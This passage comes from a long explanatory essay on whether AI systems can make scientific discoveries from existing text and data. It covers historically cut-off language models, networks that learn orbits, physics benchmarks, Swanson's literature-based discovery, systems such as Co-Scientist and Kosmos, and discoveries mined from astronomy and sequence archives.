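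These figures can understate how much later text leaked in, because a model that can't recall most of the history it was meant to learn won't recall most of the leaked material either. On the strict standard, talkie got only 34.5 per cent of the events before its cutoff right, and the best version of TypewriterLM got 6.2 per cent. Another model in the comparison showed no leaks on either standard, but it got no earlier events right on the strict one. Physicists also published their work on relativity in long-running journals, so the catalogue problem could affect the text that matters most. If one of these models produced general relativity, its makers would have to search the training text for leaks before anyone should believe the result.

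A model's failure to make a discovery is even weaker evidence, because the models are so poor at science. Luo and colleagues gave them multiple-choice science questions from school tests, where guessing would score about 25 per cent. On the harder set, Hla's model scored 23.9 per cent, TypewriterLM 27.9 per cent and talkie 35.6 per cent. If a model of this quality would have a one in a thousand chance of finding general relativity when the record of 1911 was sufficient to determine it, its failure would provide only about 0.0014 bits of evidence that the record was insufficient.

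The models were also trained on only part of the historical record. TypewriterLM's training text is all in English, and Einstein wrote his papers of that period in German. Papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13 per cent of the text, though the books also include some science. Poor scanning also makes the text they do have less useful. Levine and colleagues found that models learn only 30 per cent as efficiently from ordinary scanned text as from text transcribed by people, and that simple cleaning raises this to about 70 per cent.

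Larger models will help, but the limited supply of old text restricts how large they can usefully be. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A more recent cutoff would allow much stronger models, which could be tested on discoveries from the last few years. Finance researchers have already trained models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, but the largest has only four billion parameters.

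### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Researchers can rule out leaks completely by generating the data themselves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did this with the simulated solar systems that Djajadikerta uses as an example of induction without understanding. They trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict where planets would go next, and it did so almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

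$$F = \frac{GMm}{r^2}$$

where M is the mass of the sun, m the mass of the planet and r the distance between them.

The network predicted the force poorly even after a little extra training, which should have been enough if it had learned something like Newton's law from the orbits. Vafa and colleagues used another program to find the formula that best described its predictions, and got a different nonsensical formula for each of five samples of solar systems. Three of the five formulas did not involve distance. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities instead, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

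The data may explain part of the failure. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but its orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass, because heavy and light planets at the same distance fall towards their sun equally fast. The only sign of the planet's mass is the sun's small movement in response. Jupiter moves our Sun by about 0.005 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, but the network received positions rounded to steps of about 0.014 times that distance. This can't explain the whole failure, though, because orbits do show how gravity weakens with distance.

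Vafa and colleagues found something similar in the board game Othello. Networks that nearly always predicted legal moves often got the positions of the pieces wrong when asked to reconstruct the board. The wrong boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones. The networks had learned little about the board beyond what they needed to predict the next move.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) showed in *From Kepler to Newton* that the result for orbits depends on how researchers build the network. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so before training, two neighbouring positions had no more in common than two distant ones. The network never fully learned which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues represented positions as ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep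 small errors from building up.

They then varied how many past positions the network could see. Over a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give a planet's next position from the last two:

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\mathbf{r}_t}{|\mathbf{r}_t|^3}(\Delta t)^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. A network given only two positions has to compute that pull to predict well. Liu and colleagues found that such a network represented the force internally, with an accuracy (R²) of about 0.999, where 1 is perfect. A network given 100 positions learned Kepler's description of orbits instead of Newton's explanation. It represented the shape of the planet's ellipse almost perfectly but the force less accurately, at about 0.9.

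The network that learned Kepler's ellipses also made better predictions, so training a network to predict more data of the same kind did not favour Newton's theory. But an engineer sending a spacecraft past Jupiter needs Newton's theory, because the spacecraft's path won't be a simple ellipse around the Sun. The orbits contained enough information for a network to represent the force, but it did so only when the researchers limited its input. They acknowledge that they could recognise the force inside the network only because they already knew what to look for. All their simulated planets orbited a sun of the same mass, so the network did not have to learn how gravity depends on mass.

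### Whether language models can think of new theories

Zahavy cites Vafa's result to support his claim that language models could not have made Einstein's leap. He argues that Einstein must have used abduction, because he had too little data for induction and deduction cannot supply its own premises. In Zahavy's account, Einstein imagined how it would feel to fall or to stand in an accelerating lift, which drew on physical experience that language models lack. Zahavy thinks future systems might make the leap if they could act inside realistic simulations of the physical world.

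Zahavy says that Newton's theory had almost no errors for a learning system to correct. This is true for a network trained to reduce its average error, because Mercury's unexplained drift of 43 arcseconds a century is less than a ten-millionth of the angle the planet travels in that time. But a good reasoner compares an error with the uncertainty of the measurement. By the same calculation that favoured the final theory over Einstein's draft by 21 bits, the drift favours general relativity over Newton's theory by about 58 bits, unless unseen matter near the Sun explains it. Zahavy suggests that an AI looking for the simplest description might instead add the planet Vulcan, as many astronomers did. That is possible, but the explanation must also specify the planet's mass and orbit, and every failed search makes it more complicated.

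Zahavy concedes that an AI could deduce a good deal. He thinks it could notice that Newton's instantaneous gravity conflicts with special relativity, and that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. It might even find Einstein's mistake about weak gravity by systematically dropping one assumption at a time. Einstein had published the most important of his assumptions by 1911, so if Zahavy is right, a strong enough model might pass Hassabis's version of the test.

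The claim that the leap needs physical experience is the weakest part of the argument. Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but his account of how he found the theory doesn't show that others would have to find it the same way. In the 1960s Richard Feynman and Steven Weinberg derived Einstein's equations from the quantum theory of a massless particle that carries gravity. They knew the answer in advance, but their derivations show that the theory can be reached without imagining a fall.

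The evidence about language models is mixed. Zahavy cites 2024 studies in which models struggled with arithmetic, but they have improved enormously since then. Liu and colleagues also showed that Vafa's negative result came partly from how the network received its data. By contrast, *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) introduced a test of whether language models can infer the hidden hypothesis behind observed behaviour, and its title suggests that they cannot. None of this directly tests whether a strong model without knowledge of Einstein's work could think of the equivalence principle, because the models with early cutoffs are too weak for such a test.

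### Problems that need no new data

AI systems do far better when the answer follows from theories they already have. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) is a set of 50 theoretical physics research problems whose solutions nobody had published. A leading expert in the right specialty could solve a typical one in about a day. *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)* (Tabarrok, 2026) reproduces one about the behaviour of a one-dimensional quantum system at a special point where its usual description breaks down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 without human hints, at an average cost of less than $3 per problem.

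Kagan-Kans (2026) recounts in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that Astra seemed at first to have solved only about 90 per cent of the problems. Suvrat Raju, the physicist who led the project, and his colleagues showed Astra the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the humans had made the mistakes, and it was right. The one problem it missed was something of a trick question. Andreas Karch, who had written one of the faulty solutions, now gives Astra one of his old papers every day, and it has a comment on almost all of them. Published papers in other fields presumably contain many mistakes too, and a superintelligence could find some of them without any new measurements.

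The AI systems did almost as well on *TheoPhysEval* without access to the web or the background papers as with it. The paper suggests that they had memorised much of the literature. That makes them a reasonable stand-in for someone who has read the public record, at least in this field.

Mathematics provides even clearer examples. According to 虎嗅网's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article on AI in physics, OpenAI solved one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. In November a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for 167 years, although the axioms of mathematics already implied the answer. A computer has checked all 17 million or so lines of the proof.

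Even a very difficult proof may tell physicists little that is new about the world. In October, OpenAI proved that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. The 1,147-page proof confirmed something physicists already took for granted, so it gave them no new phenomenon to look for.

The problems in *TheoPhysEval* also leave out a large part of research, because a physicist had already chosen each question and knew it had an answer. Sous argues in *Is Physics Dead?* (2026) that the hardest part of physics is usually deciding which calculation matters. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) comes closer to testing this. Its 56 tasks, which 42 physicists based on their own research, require an AI system to read the literature, plan a study, carry it out and write a paper. The best of 26 set-ups passed 46 of its 168 attempts, or 27 per cent. Reviewers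 who read the attempts blamed the failures on careless reasoning and a lack of expert intuition rather than gaps in the systems' knowledge of physics.

Faulty tests can also cause low scores. Sous and his colleagues reviewed 250 answers that six physics tests had marked wrong and found that only 12 contained real physics errors, according to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026). After they fixed the faulty questions, scores that had been as low as 30 per cent rose to as much as 94 per cent. *FrontierPhysics* may also have faults, but its reviewers examined how the systems failed as well as their scores.

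Matthew Ginsberg of Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, took a stronger view at a meeting covered by Physics World. He said that asking good questions is still entirely a human skill, and that language models can only give the consensus answer to a hard question. Astra's corrections are a small counterexample, since it kept its results when the experts' solutions disagreed with them. But those corrections were to calculations, and Ginsberg was talking mainly about choosing what to calculate.

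### Why physicists still expect to need experiments

Kagan-Kans spoke to Raju and half a dozen other theorists, who all said AI was beginning to transform their field. Raju said that AI has more or less reached the ceiling of "well-defined calculations that people can do". But Kagan-Kans argues that physics may not follow the same path as mathematics, because experiment ties it to the real world. Its deepest questions are also so open that it is unclear how quickly AI can help.

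In November 2026 the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, of Stanford and OpenAI, published an 83-page theory of quantum gravity. GPT-6 Astra had helped him with several of the calculations and proofs over several months. Physicists immediately disagreed about whether the theory holds up, according to Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*. Better mathematicians, human or artificial, could settle whether it is consistent but not whether it is true, because the machine needed to observe the effects of quantum gravity is far beyond present technology (虎嗅网, *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？*, 2026).

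AI may even make it harder to choose between theories. According to the same article, physicists submitted about 30 per cent more papers on high-energy theory in 2026 than the year before. Annual growth had never exceeded 8 per cent in the previous 20 years. If the number of serious candidates grows without new data, each one becomes less likely to be right.

Other recent work has a better chance of being useful without new data. The Standard Model describes the known particles very accurately, but physicists have never had a complete mathematical definition of it that works when the forces are strong. In October 2026, Nathaniel Craig, a physicist and a visiting scientist at OpenAI, proposed one that divides space and time into a fine grid. According to 凤凰网's *困扰物理学界50多年的难题，科学家靠GPT-6 Astra给出新方案* (2026), Craig had the idea but could not prove that it covered every necessary case, and GPT-6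 Astra led the work on the proof. If the definition holds up, it could help physicists calculate consequences of the known laws that nobody can yet work out.

虎嗅网 reports that physicists do not yet recognise any major discovery in their field as led by AI, and puts physics about 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. *TheoPhysEval* also notes the lack of breakthroughs by AI agents in theoretical physics. This may be because AI systems are still poor at choosing questions, which better systems could overcome, or because the existing data do not contain the answers. Fundamental physics has too few unexplained measurements to show which reason matters more. Fields such as biology have many, so their old papers give an AI system many more unexplained results to reason from.

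## New findings from combining published papers

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that the scientific literature contains "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published papers but that nobody has drawn. Suppose some researchers show that A affects B, and others show that B affects C. If neither group reads the other's papers, nobody may think to ask whether A affects C. Researchers now call the search for such links literature-based discovery.

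Evidence can also be scattered across weak studies of a single question. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* adds this form of hidden knowledge to Swanson's undrawn conclusions. In 1992 Joseph Lau and colleagues pooled 33 trials of streptokinase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack, adding them one at a time in date order. By 1973 the first eight trials, with 2,432 patients, had together shown that the drug saves lives. Anyone with the journals of that year could have worked this out without a new experiment. Researchers enrolled another 34,542 patients over the next 15 years, and the estimated benefit hardly changed.

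### Fish oil and magnesium

Swanson's first case was Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the small arteries of the fingers close up. *EpiphaNet* retraces his search. He found a few reports that patients with Raynaud's had unusually thick blood and stiff red cells. He then searched the literature on those blood properties for titles that did not mention Raynaud's, and found that fish oil makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. Swanson therefore proposed fish oil as a treatment for Raynaud's, a connection no paper had made.

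Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues at Albany Medical College soon tested it and reported the results in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients capsules of either fish oil or olive oil and cooled their hands. After six weeks on fish oil, the median time before blood stopped flowing in the test finger had risen from 31 to 47 minutes. Among patients who had Raynaud's without an underlying disease, the cold no longer set off an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit.

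Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, cited the Albany trial as support for his method, though it is rather weak support. The trial report gave a 5 per cent probability of a difference as large as 5 in 11 against 1 in 9 arising by chance, but Fisher's exact test, the usual choice for groups this small, gives about 16 per cent. Few people followed up the trial. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found five. Three were about text mining, one was the Albany trial, and the last found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a rare blood disorder.

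The evidence is better for magnesium and migraine, which Swanson connected in 1988 through eleven indirect links, including epileptic seizures. The idea was not entirely new, since the physiologist Burton Altura had discussed magnesium as a migraine treatment in 1985. *Low brain magnesium in migraine* (1989) reported that patients had low magnesium in their brains during an attack. In *Prophylaxis of migraine with oral magnesium* (1996), a trial with 81 patients, attacks became 42 per cent less frequent with magnesium and 16 per cent with a placebo. American guidelines rate magnesium as "probably effective", and New York Headache Center's *More magnesium, fewer migraines* (2019) attributes the word "probably" to badly designed trials.

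The essay *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?* points out that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraines himself, and argues that he brought prior knowledge to the literature rather than simply finding the links there. His illnesses explain why he asked about those two diseases, but not how he arrived at fish oil and magnesium. Still, people who tried to repeat his search found it hard to pick out fish oil without already knowing the answer.

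### Why most indirect links are useless

Swanson and the psychiatrist Neil Smalheiser partly automated the method in a program called Arrowsmith. A user gives it two sets of papers, and it lists the terms that appear in the titles of both. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) describes its filters, which include a hand-made list of several thousand words to ignore. An expert still has to decide which remaining terms are meaningful.

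Wren showed how long such lists can get. He took 12.9 million records from MEDLINE, the main index of medical papers, and linked any two genes, diseases, drugs or other items that appeared in the same title or abstract. This gave 10.9 million links between 112,805 items, or about 190 links per item. Many items link to a very common term such as "blood", which links to much of the network, so almost any item is indirectly connected to most others.

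When Wren ranked 112,805 items by how many links they shared with Raynaud's, fish oil came 1,025th. In the ranking for migraine, magnesium came 166th. Picking one item out of 112,805 takes about 17 bits of information, and the ranking supplied about seven of them for fish oil. Swanson or a later experiment had to supply the other ten. A measure that gave more weight to specific links ranked both items lower, although it generally ranked known connections much better.

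These programs also ignore what the papers claim. A paper reporting that fish oil thickens the blood would create the same link as one reporting that fish oil thins it. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends working with claims and evidence instead of words that occur together. Language models can do this, and it should eliminate a large share of the false candidates.

But two true links can still make a false one. If r is the correlation between two quantities, from −1 to 1, then knowing how A correlates with B and B with C only restricts the correlation between A and C to the range

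$$r_{AB}\,r_{BC} \pm \sqrt{(1-r_{AB}^2)(1-r_{BC}^2)}$$

If the correlations between A and B and between B and C are both 0.3, which is respectable in medicine, the correlation between A and C can be anywhere from −0.82 to 1, so more of A could go with more of C or with less. If A and C are connected only through B, their correlation is 0.09, and a study would need nearly a thousand people to detect it reliably. When the two known correlations are equal, each has to exceed about 0.71 before the direction of the third is certain.

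### Scoring predictions against later papers

For years, developers mostly judged a new program by whether it could rediscover Swanson's links, because they had no other agreed standard. The common alternative is to give the program only papers published up to a certain date and count how many of the links it predicts appear in later papers. *Dyport* (2023) calls this time-slicing and still lists evaluation among the field's major problems.

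If a program makes 100 predictions and ten of them appear in papers from the next five years, it scores 10 per cent. The other 90 count as errors even if nobody has tested them. The score therefore rewards a program for predicting what researchers were about to study anyway. A true link that everyone would have overlooked for another 30 years counts against it, though that is the kind of link a superintelligence might contribute. Simple versions of the test also count any later paper that mentions both items, so the study that found no significant effect of fish oil would confirm Swanson's prediction.

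Language models add the risk that their training data included the hidden papers, a risk shared by the models trained only on old text. *BioDisco* (2025) tests a system built on GPT-4.1, whose training data ends in June 2024, against later discoveries. *Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) restricts its system to evidence from before the cutoff. These precautions prevent a system from using later findings, but they can't show which of the untested predictions are true.

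In the best-known result of this kind, Vahe Tshitoyan and colleagues trained a program in 2019 on 3.3 million materials science abstracts published between 1922 and 2018. The program gave each of about 500,000 words a list of 200 numbers, so that words used in similar contexts got similar numbers. The researchers ranked chemical formulas by how close their numbers were to those for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. A compound that no abstract had called thermoelectric could still rank highly if it often appeared near the same words as known thermoelectrics.

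Tshitoyan's group repeated this for each year since 2001, using only abstracts published before that year. On average, the 50 top-ranked new compounds were eight times as likely to be studied as thermoelectrics within five years as a random material, and three times as likely as a random material with a band gap, which thermoelectrics need. The second comparison is fairer, because any chemist would know to look for a band gap. Three of the top five compounds in the 2009 ranking showed good thermoelectric properties within a decade. One was copper gallium telluride, which other researchers reported in 2012.

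These figures mostly measure whether researchers became interested in a compound, not whether it worked. But compounds closer to the word also tended to have a higher power factor, which measures how well a material generates electricity from a temperature difference. The program had therefore extracted some physics from the abstracts, although it started with no information about chemistry.

### What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 proposed

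The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade studying how certain stretches of DNA spread between species of bacteria. These stretches build their own protein shells but need tails to attach to a new cell and deliver the DNA. Laboratory experiments showed that the stretches use tails from viruses of unrelated species (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025). Before that result was public, Penadés put the question to Co-Scientist, a Google system in which language models propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), it returned five explanations within two days, with the right one at the top.

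Much of the answer had already been published. A 2023 paper by the same group showed that these stretches of DNA steal tails from viruses, and Co-Scientist was given that paper. At the time, the researchers thought the tails had to come from viruses infecting the same cell. They learned only later that the stretches can also pick up loose tails outside it. Co-Scientist may have done well because it overlooked the assumption that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that everything it needed had already been published, but in separate pieces.

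The researchers also helped the system by giving it their research question, introduction and list of references, according to Horizons' *Large language models*. Maria Liakata, a language-processing researcher at Queen Mary University in London, was not surprised that an AI could combine existing information this way, and urged caution about the study. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) chose a problem they had already solved because checking a new hypothesis can take decades (*AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer*). Only the laboratory results showed which of the system's five explanations was correct. Penadés says in an interview quoted in *ay ay ay ai* that the other four also made sense, and that his group is now working on one it had never considered.

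In another test, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. He picked two himself, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This is weak evidence that Co-Scientist chooses better, because if two of the five drugs work, there is a 30 per cent chance that both would be among its three by luck. Steven O'Reilly of the biotech company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs Co-Scientist had suggested were already well known to reduce scarring.

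Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, worked on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In 2025 it proposed helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris, and listed drugs that might do this. People tested the drugs on cultured cells, and one that worked was a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK. After analysing the results, Robin suggested more drugs, including ripasudil, which worked even better. Doctors in Japan already prescribe ripasudil as eye drops for glaucoma.

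FutureHouse said that nobody had previously proposed ripasudil for dry macular degeneration. But biologists already used ROCK blockers to grow these cells, and in 2015 Souska Zandi and colleagues had suggested blocking one form of ROCK to treat macular degeneration. Robin therefore contributed a specific drug for a specific form of the disease, and it chose that drug only after it had results from the first round of experiments. The cell tests also don't show whether ripasudil would help patients.

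Kosmos, which FutureHouse's commercial spin-off Edison Scientific announced in November 2025, gives the best measure of how reliable such systems are. It starts from a dataset and a research goal, then spends up to 12 hours analysing the data and reading about 1,500 papers. Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three of its reports and judged 79 per cent of them accurate. The rate depended a great deal on the type of statement:

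| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Results of data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claims about the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretations combining the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Kosmos was least accurate at combining findings, which literature-based discovery depends on. The estimate is based on only 19 statements, so the true accuracy rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 77 per cent. At the measured rate, a conclusion that depends on three interpretations would have all three right about one time in five. Edison also presented seven discoveries from Kosmos. Three matched findings that human researchers had already made but Kosmos had not read, and Edison described the other four as new.

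After trials on problems such as plant immunity and antibiotic resistance, Google DeepMind (2026) announced in May 2026 that it would begin offering Co-Scientist to researchers who registered their interest.

### Old solutions to Erdős problems

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician in Manchester, keeps a website listing more than a thousand problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, said in a post that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post. GPT-5 had found papers that already contained the solutions. The website had listed the problems as "open" only because Bloom did not know of a published solution.

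The finds are still better evidence of unused knowledge in the literature than most of the medical cases, because the answers were complete and mathematicians could check them without an experiment. Even the person who maintained the list of Erdős problems had not known these answers existed. AI systems have since solved some Erdős problems themselves.

In early 2026 Tony Feng and colleagues made a more systematic search, running a Google system on 700 problems that the website listed as open. They resolved 13, eight of which already had a published solution. Those eight are about 1 per cent of the 700, but the true share of problems with published solutions is probably higher, since the system may have missed some papers and people had already removed the earlier finds from the list. Checking took a lot of work, because 137 of the 200 answers that experts could clearly grade were fundamentally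 flawed.

### How much is still unconnected

Medicine has no list of open questions like Bloom's, so any estimate is much rougher. Wren's 112,805 items form about 6.4 billion pairs, and by 2003 papers had mentioned only 0.17 per cent of them together. If more than half of the rest are indirectly connected, there are over three billion candidates. If one in a million of these is both true and useful, there are about 3,000 discoveries to make, and if one in 10,000 is, there are about 300,000. Nobody knows the real fraction, because researchers test only candidates that already look promising. Measuring a rate of one in a million directly would take millions of experiments on randomly chosen pairs.

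The published successes may also understate what is possible. The essay on hidden knowledge argues that anyone with a really good method would keep it secret and patent the discoveries. One in a million seems a cautious guess, given that a few laboratory tests have already found several promising drugs. There are probably thousands of useful links to find in medicine alone. The links found so far are modest, mostly new uses for known substances, and they give little idea of what someone could design by combining dozens of papers.

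Google DeepMind calls its agents "conjecture machines" because they have made ideas easy to produce, while testing remains slow and expensive. A single invented claim can also invalidate a long report, and it may take an expert to find it.

A better reader could do some of this sorting without a laboratory if the literature contains enough separate lines of evidence. Suppose a candidate starts with a probability of one in 10,000, and each indirect connection doubles its odds. Eleven connections, the number Swanson found for magnesium, would raise the probability to about 17 per cent, and 20 would raise it to about 99 per cent. This assumes that the connections are independent, but they often rest on the same mechanism or the same few papers, some of which will be wrong. Most pairs have only one or two connections, so even perfect reasoning would leave most candidates unlikely, and a small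 trial could add more evidence than all the papers.

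## New findings from archived scientific data

Published papers mostly report what the researchers were looking for, but the measurements behind them often contain more. Researchers in many fields now deposit those measurements in public archives that anyone can search. A new search may find more examples of something already known, such as another planet. It may also produce a general rule that predicts unmeasured cases, or reveal a new law or mechanism. A system designing technology without a laboratory would gain most from rules, laws and mechanisms, but new examples are by far the most common result.

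### More planets, stars and galaxies

NASA's Kepler telescope measured the brightness of about 200,000 stars roughly every half hour from 2009 to 2013. A planet passing in front of its star dims it slightly at regular intervals. Kepler's software kept a repeating dip only if its signal was at least 7.1 times the noise. Random noise passes that threshold less than once in a trillion tests, but it passes a threshold of 5 about once in 3.5 million.

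Shallue and Vanderburg (2017), in *Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning*, trained and tested a neural network on about 15,700 signals that people had already sorted. They then searched 670 stars with several known planets or candidates, using a signal-to-noise threshold of 5, and found 513 new signals. The network scored 30 of them above 0.5 and four above 0.9. Two of those four passed further checks as planets, including Kepler-90i, the eighth known planet of its star. When the researchers measured both signals carefully, they were more than 8 times the noise, so the archived data already contained evidence that met Kepler's usual standard.

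The researchers validated the two planets statistically, by showing that other explanations, such as two background stars eclipsing each other, were very unlikely. *ExoMiner* (Valizadegan, Martinho and colleagues, 2021) validated 301 more planets with a network that uses the same diagnostic tests as human experts. Kepler's software had already flagged all 301 as candidates, so the network contributed by weighing the evidence better. *ExoMiner++ 2.0* (2026) extends the method to full-frame images from TESS, a later planet-hunting telescope.

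A much larger search used data from NEOWISE, a space telescope that NASA operated to find asteroids. In *VarWISE*, Paz, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) grouped about 189 billion detections into 456 million objects and looked for those that change in brightness. Their full catalogue lists 1.9 million, 82 per cent of them new, and a stricter version lists 457,080, about half of them new. Reliability depends on the type of object. All 262 objects they sampled from one class of eclipsing stars were eclipsing stars, but only 18 of the 212 they sampled from those labelled as supernovae were solid candidates. Most of the others looked like ordinary activity around giant black holes.

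O'Ryan and Gómez (2025), in *Identifying Astrophysical Anomalies in 99.6 Million Source Cutouts*, searched the Hubble Space Telescope's archive with a program called AnomalyMatch. They started with three pictures of edge-on discs of gas and dust around young stars, and added other odd-looking objects to the training set as they found them. The program ranked all 99.6 million images in two and a half days. O'Ryan and Gómez inspected the top 5,000 and had 1,339 left after removing duplicates. Of these, 810 did not appear in the literature. The 810 included 86 possible gravitational lenses, galaxies whose gravity bends the light of something behind them, but astronomers need more observations or modelling to confirm these. The search found no new edge-on discs, its original target.

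*Unearthing the Hidden Universe* (Chandra X-ray Observatory, 2026) describes three searches of data from the Chandra X-ray telescope that had smaller results. One found seven new pairs of cavities that black holes had blown in the surrounding gas, and another found a black hole that may have torn a star apart in 2001 or 2002. The third tested theorists' prediction that thick gas hides at least 30 per cent of growing giant black holes. Astronomers had identified only 11 per cent of those in Chandra's deepest image as hidden. An AI program picked out 67 more hidden black holes, which brought the share closer to the prediction without new observations.

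### Viruses and CRISPR systems in other people's samples

Sequencing machines read whatever genetic material is in a sample, including any from viruses. *Bioinformatics Goes Viral* notes that public databases contain many viral sequences from samples researchers collected for other purposes. By 2023, biologists had shared more than 30 quadrillion letters of sequence from over 10 million samples. *The International Virus Bioinformatics Meeting 2023* puts the direct cost of sequencing them at $3.6 billion to $14.9 billion.

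The Serratus project searched 7.4 million archived datasets for the gene that encodes an enzyme that RNA viruses use to copy themselves. Biologists knew of fewer than 5,000 species of RNA virus in 2017. Serratus and two other studies added more than 140,000, according to *Known phyla dominate the Tara Oceans RNA virome*.

Serratus could miss viruses whose enzyme has changed too much to resemble any known sequence. A later program, LucaProt, also uses the enzyme's predicted shape, which may stay recognisable for longer as a virus evolves. *Artificial Intelligence in Virus Detection* reports that LucaProt helped identify 161,979 possible species in 10,487 datasets. They fall into 180 large groups, 159 of which are not in the official classification. Only LucaProt could detect 60 of those, according to *Studying the Deep Evolution of Viruses*.

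A "species" in these counts is a cluster of similar sequences, and for most of them nobody has isolated the virus or established what it infects. Researchers also disagree about what the sequences show. One team announced five new phyla of RNA viruses from ocean samples and described some as dominant, but *Known phyla dominate the Tara Oceans RNA virome* reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. *A parasite odyssey* used public data to find an RNA virus inside *Toxoplasma gondii*, a parasite that can infect the human brain. Its authors suspect that hidden viruses contribute to some unexplained neurological diseases. Biologists would have to test this in cells, animals or patients.

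These searches are getting easier. *Logan* describes how a team assembled the fragments in 27.3 million public datasets into longer sequences in about 30 hours and made most of them searchable. LucaVirus, a successor to LucaProt, also looks for viral shell proteins (*Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses*).

In *Uncovering the functional diversity of rare CRISPR-Cas systems with deep terascale clustering*, Altae-Tran, Kannan and colleagues (2023) searched for unknown relatives of CRISPR, the bacterial immune system that Mojica's group had recognised from database matches. Bacterial genes that work together often sit side by side, so the team looked for genes that repeatedly appear next to CRISPR repeats. They first had to sort the proteins in the databases into families. Comparing a billion proteins with one another would take about 5 × 10<sup>17</sup> comparisons.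 Their algorithm gives similar proteins matching codes and compares only proteins whose codes match, which reduces the work to roughly 3 × 10<sup>10</sup> steps.

The search found 188 previously unreported groups of CRISPR-linked genes. A gene's position suggests that it helps with immunity but doesn't show exactly what it does, so the team tested several systems in the laboratory, including a new type that attacks RNA. Biologists used the archived data to choose a few systems to test from an enormous number, then established the mechanisms by experiment.

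### The first fast radio burst

In 2000 and 2001, the Parkes radio telescope in Australia surveyed two nearby galaxies for pulsars, which are spinning stars that emit regular radio pulses. Lorimer, Bailes and colleagues (2007), in *A bright millisecond radio burst of extragalactic origin*, searched the recordings again for single pulses. They found one from 24 August 2001 that had lasted less than five milliseconds. Electrons in space delay low radio frequencies more than high ones, by

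$$\Delta t \approx 4.15\ \text{ms} \times DM \times \left(\frac{1}{f_1^2}-\frac{1}{f_2^2}\right)$$

where the frequencies f<sub>1</sub> and f<sub>2</sub> are in gigahertz and DM, the dispersion measure, is the amount of electrons along the way. The burst had a DM of 375, so the lowest frequencies in the recording arrived about 0.35 seconds after the highest. Our galaxy accounts for a DM of only about 25 in that direction, so the burst had almost certainly come from far outside it.

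The survey had observed about 1/4,500 of the sky for 20 days and recorded one burst, which implies about 225 bursts a day over the whole sky. McLaughlin, Lorimer and Bailes (2024) recall in *The discovery and significance of fast radio bursts* that they made the discovery by applying tools they already had to archived data.

One burst was not enough to establish a new phenomenon. Lorimer and colleagues checked 90 hours of other observations of the same spot, 40 of them new, and found no repeat. In 2011, archive searches found similar signals that seemed to come from near the telescope, which astronomers later traced to the observatory's microwave ovens. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2019) says that strong support came only in 2013, when astronomers reported more bursts from a newer survey.

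Archived data can also contain new objects that nobody can yet explain. *Enabling New Discoveries with Machine Learning* (Lochner, 2026) describes a program that learns from an astronomer's ratings which unusual objects are interesting. The program found SAURON, a ring-shaped source unlike any other known, in data from the MeerKAT radio telescope. SAURON may be what remains after two giant black holes merged, but astronomers have not yet determined its physics.

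### How AlphaFold predicts protein structures

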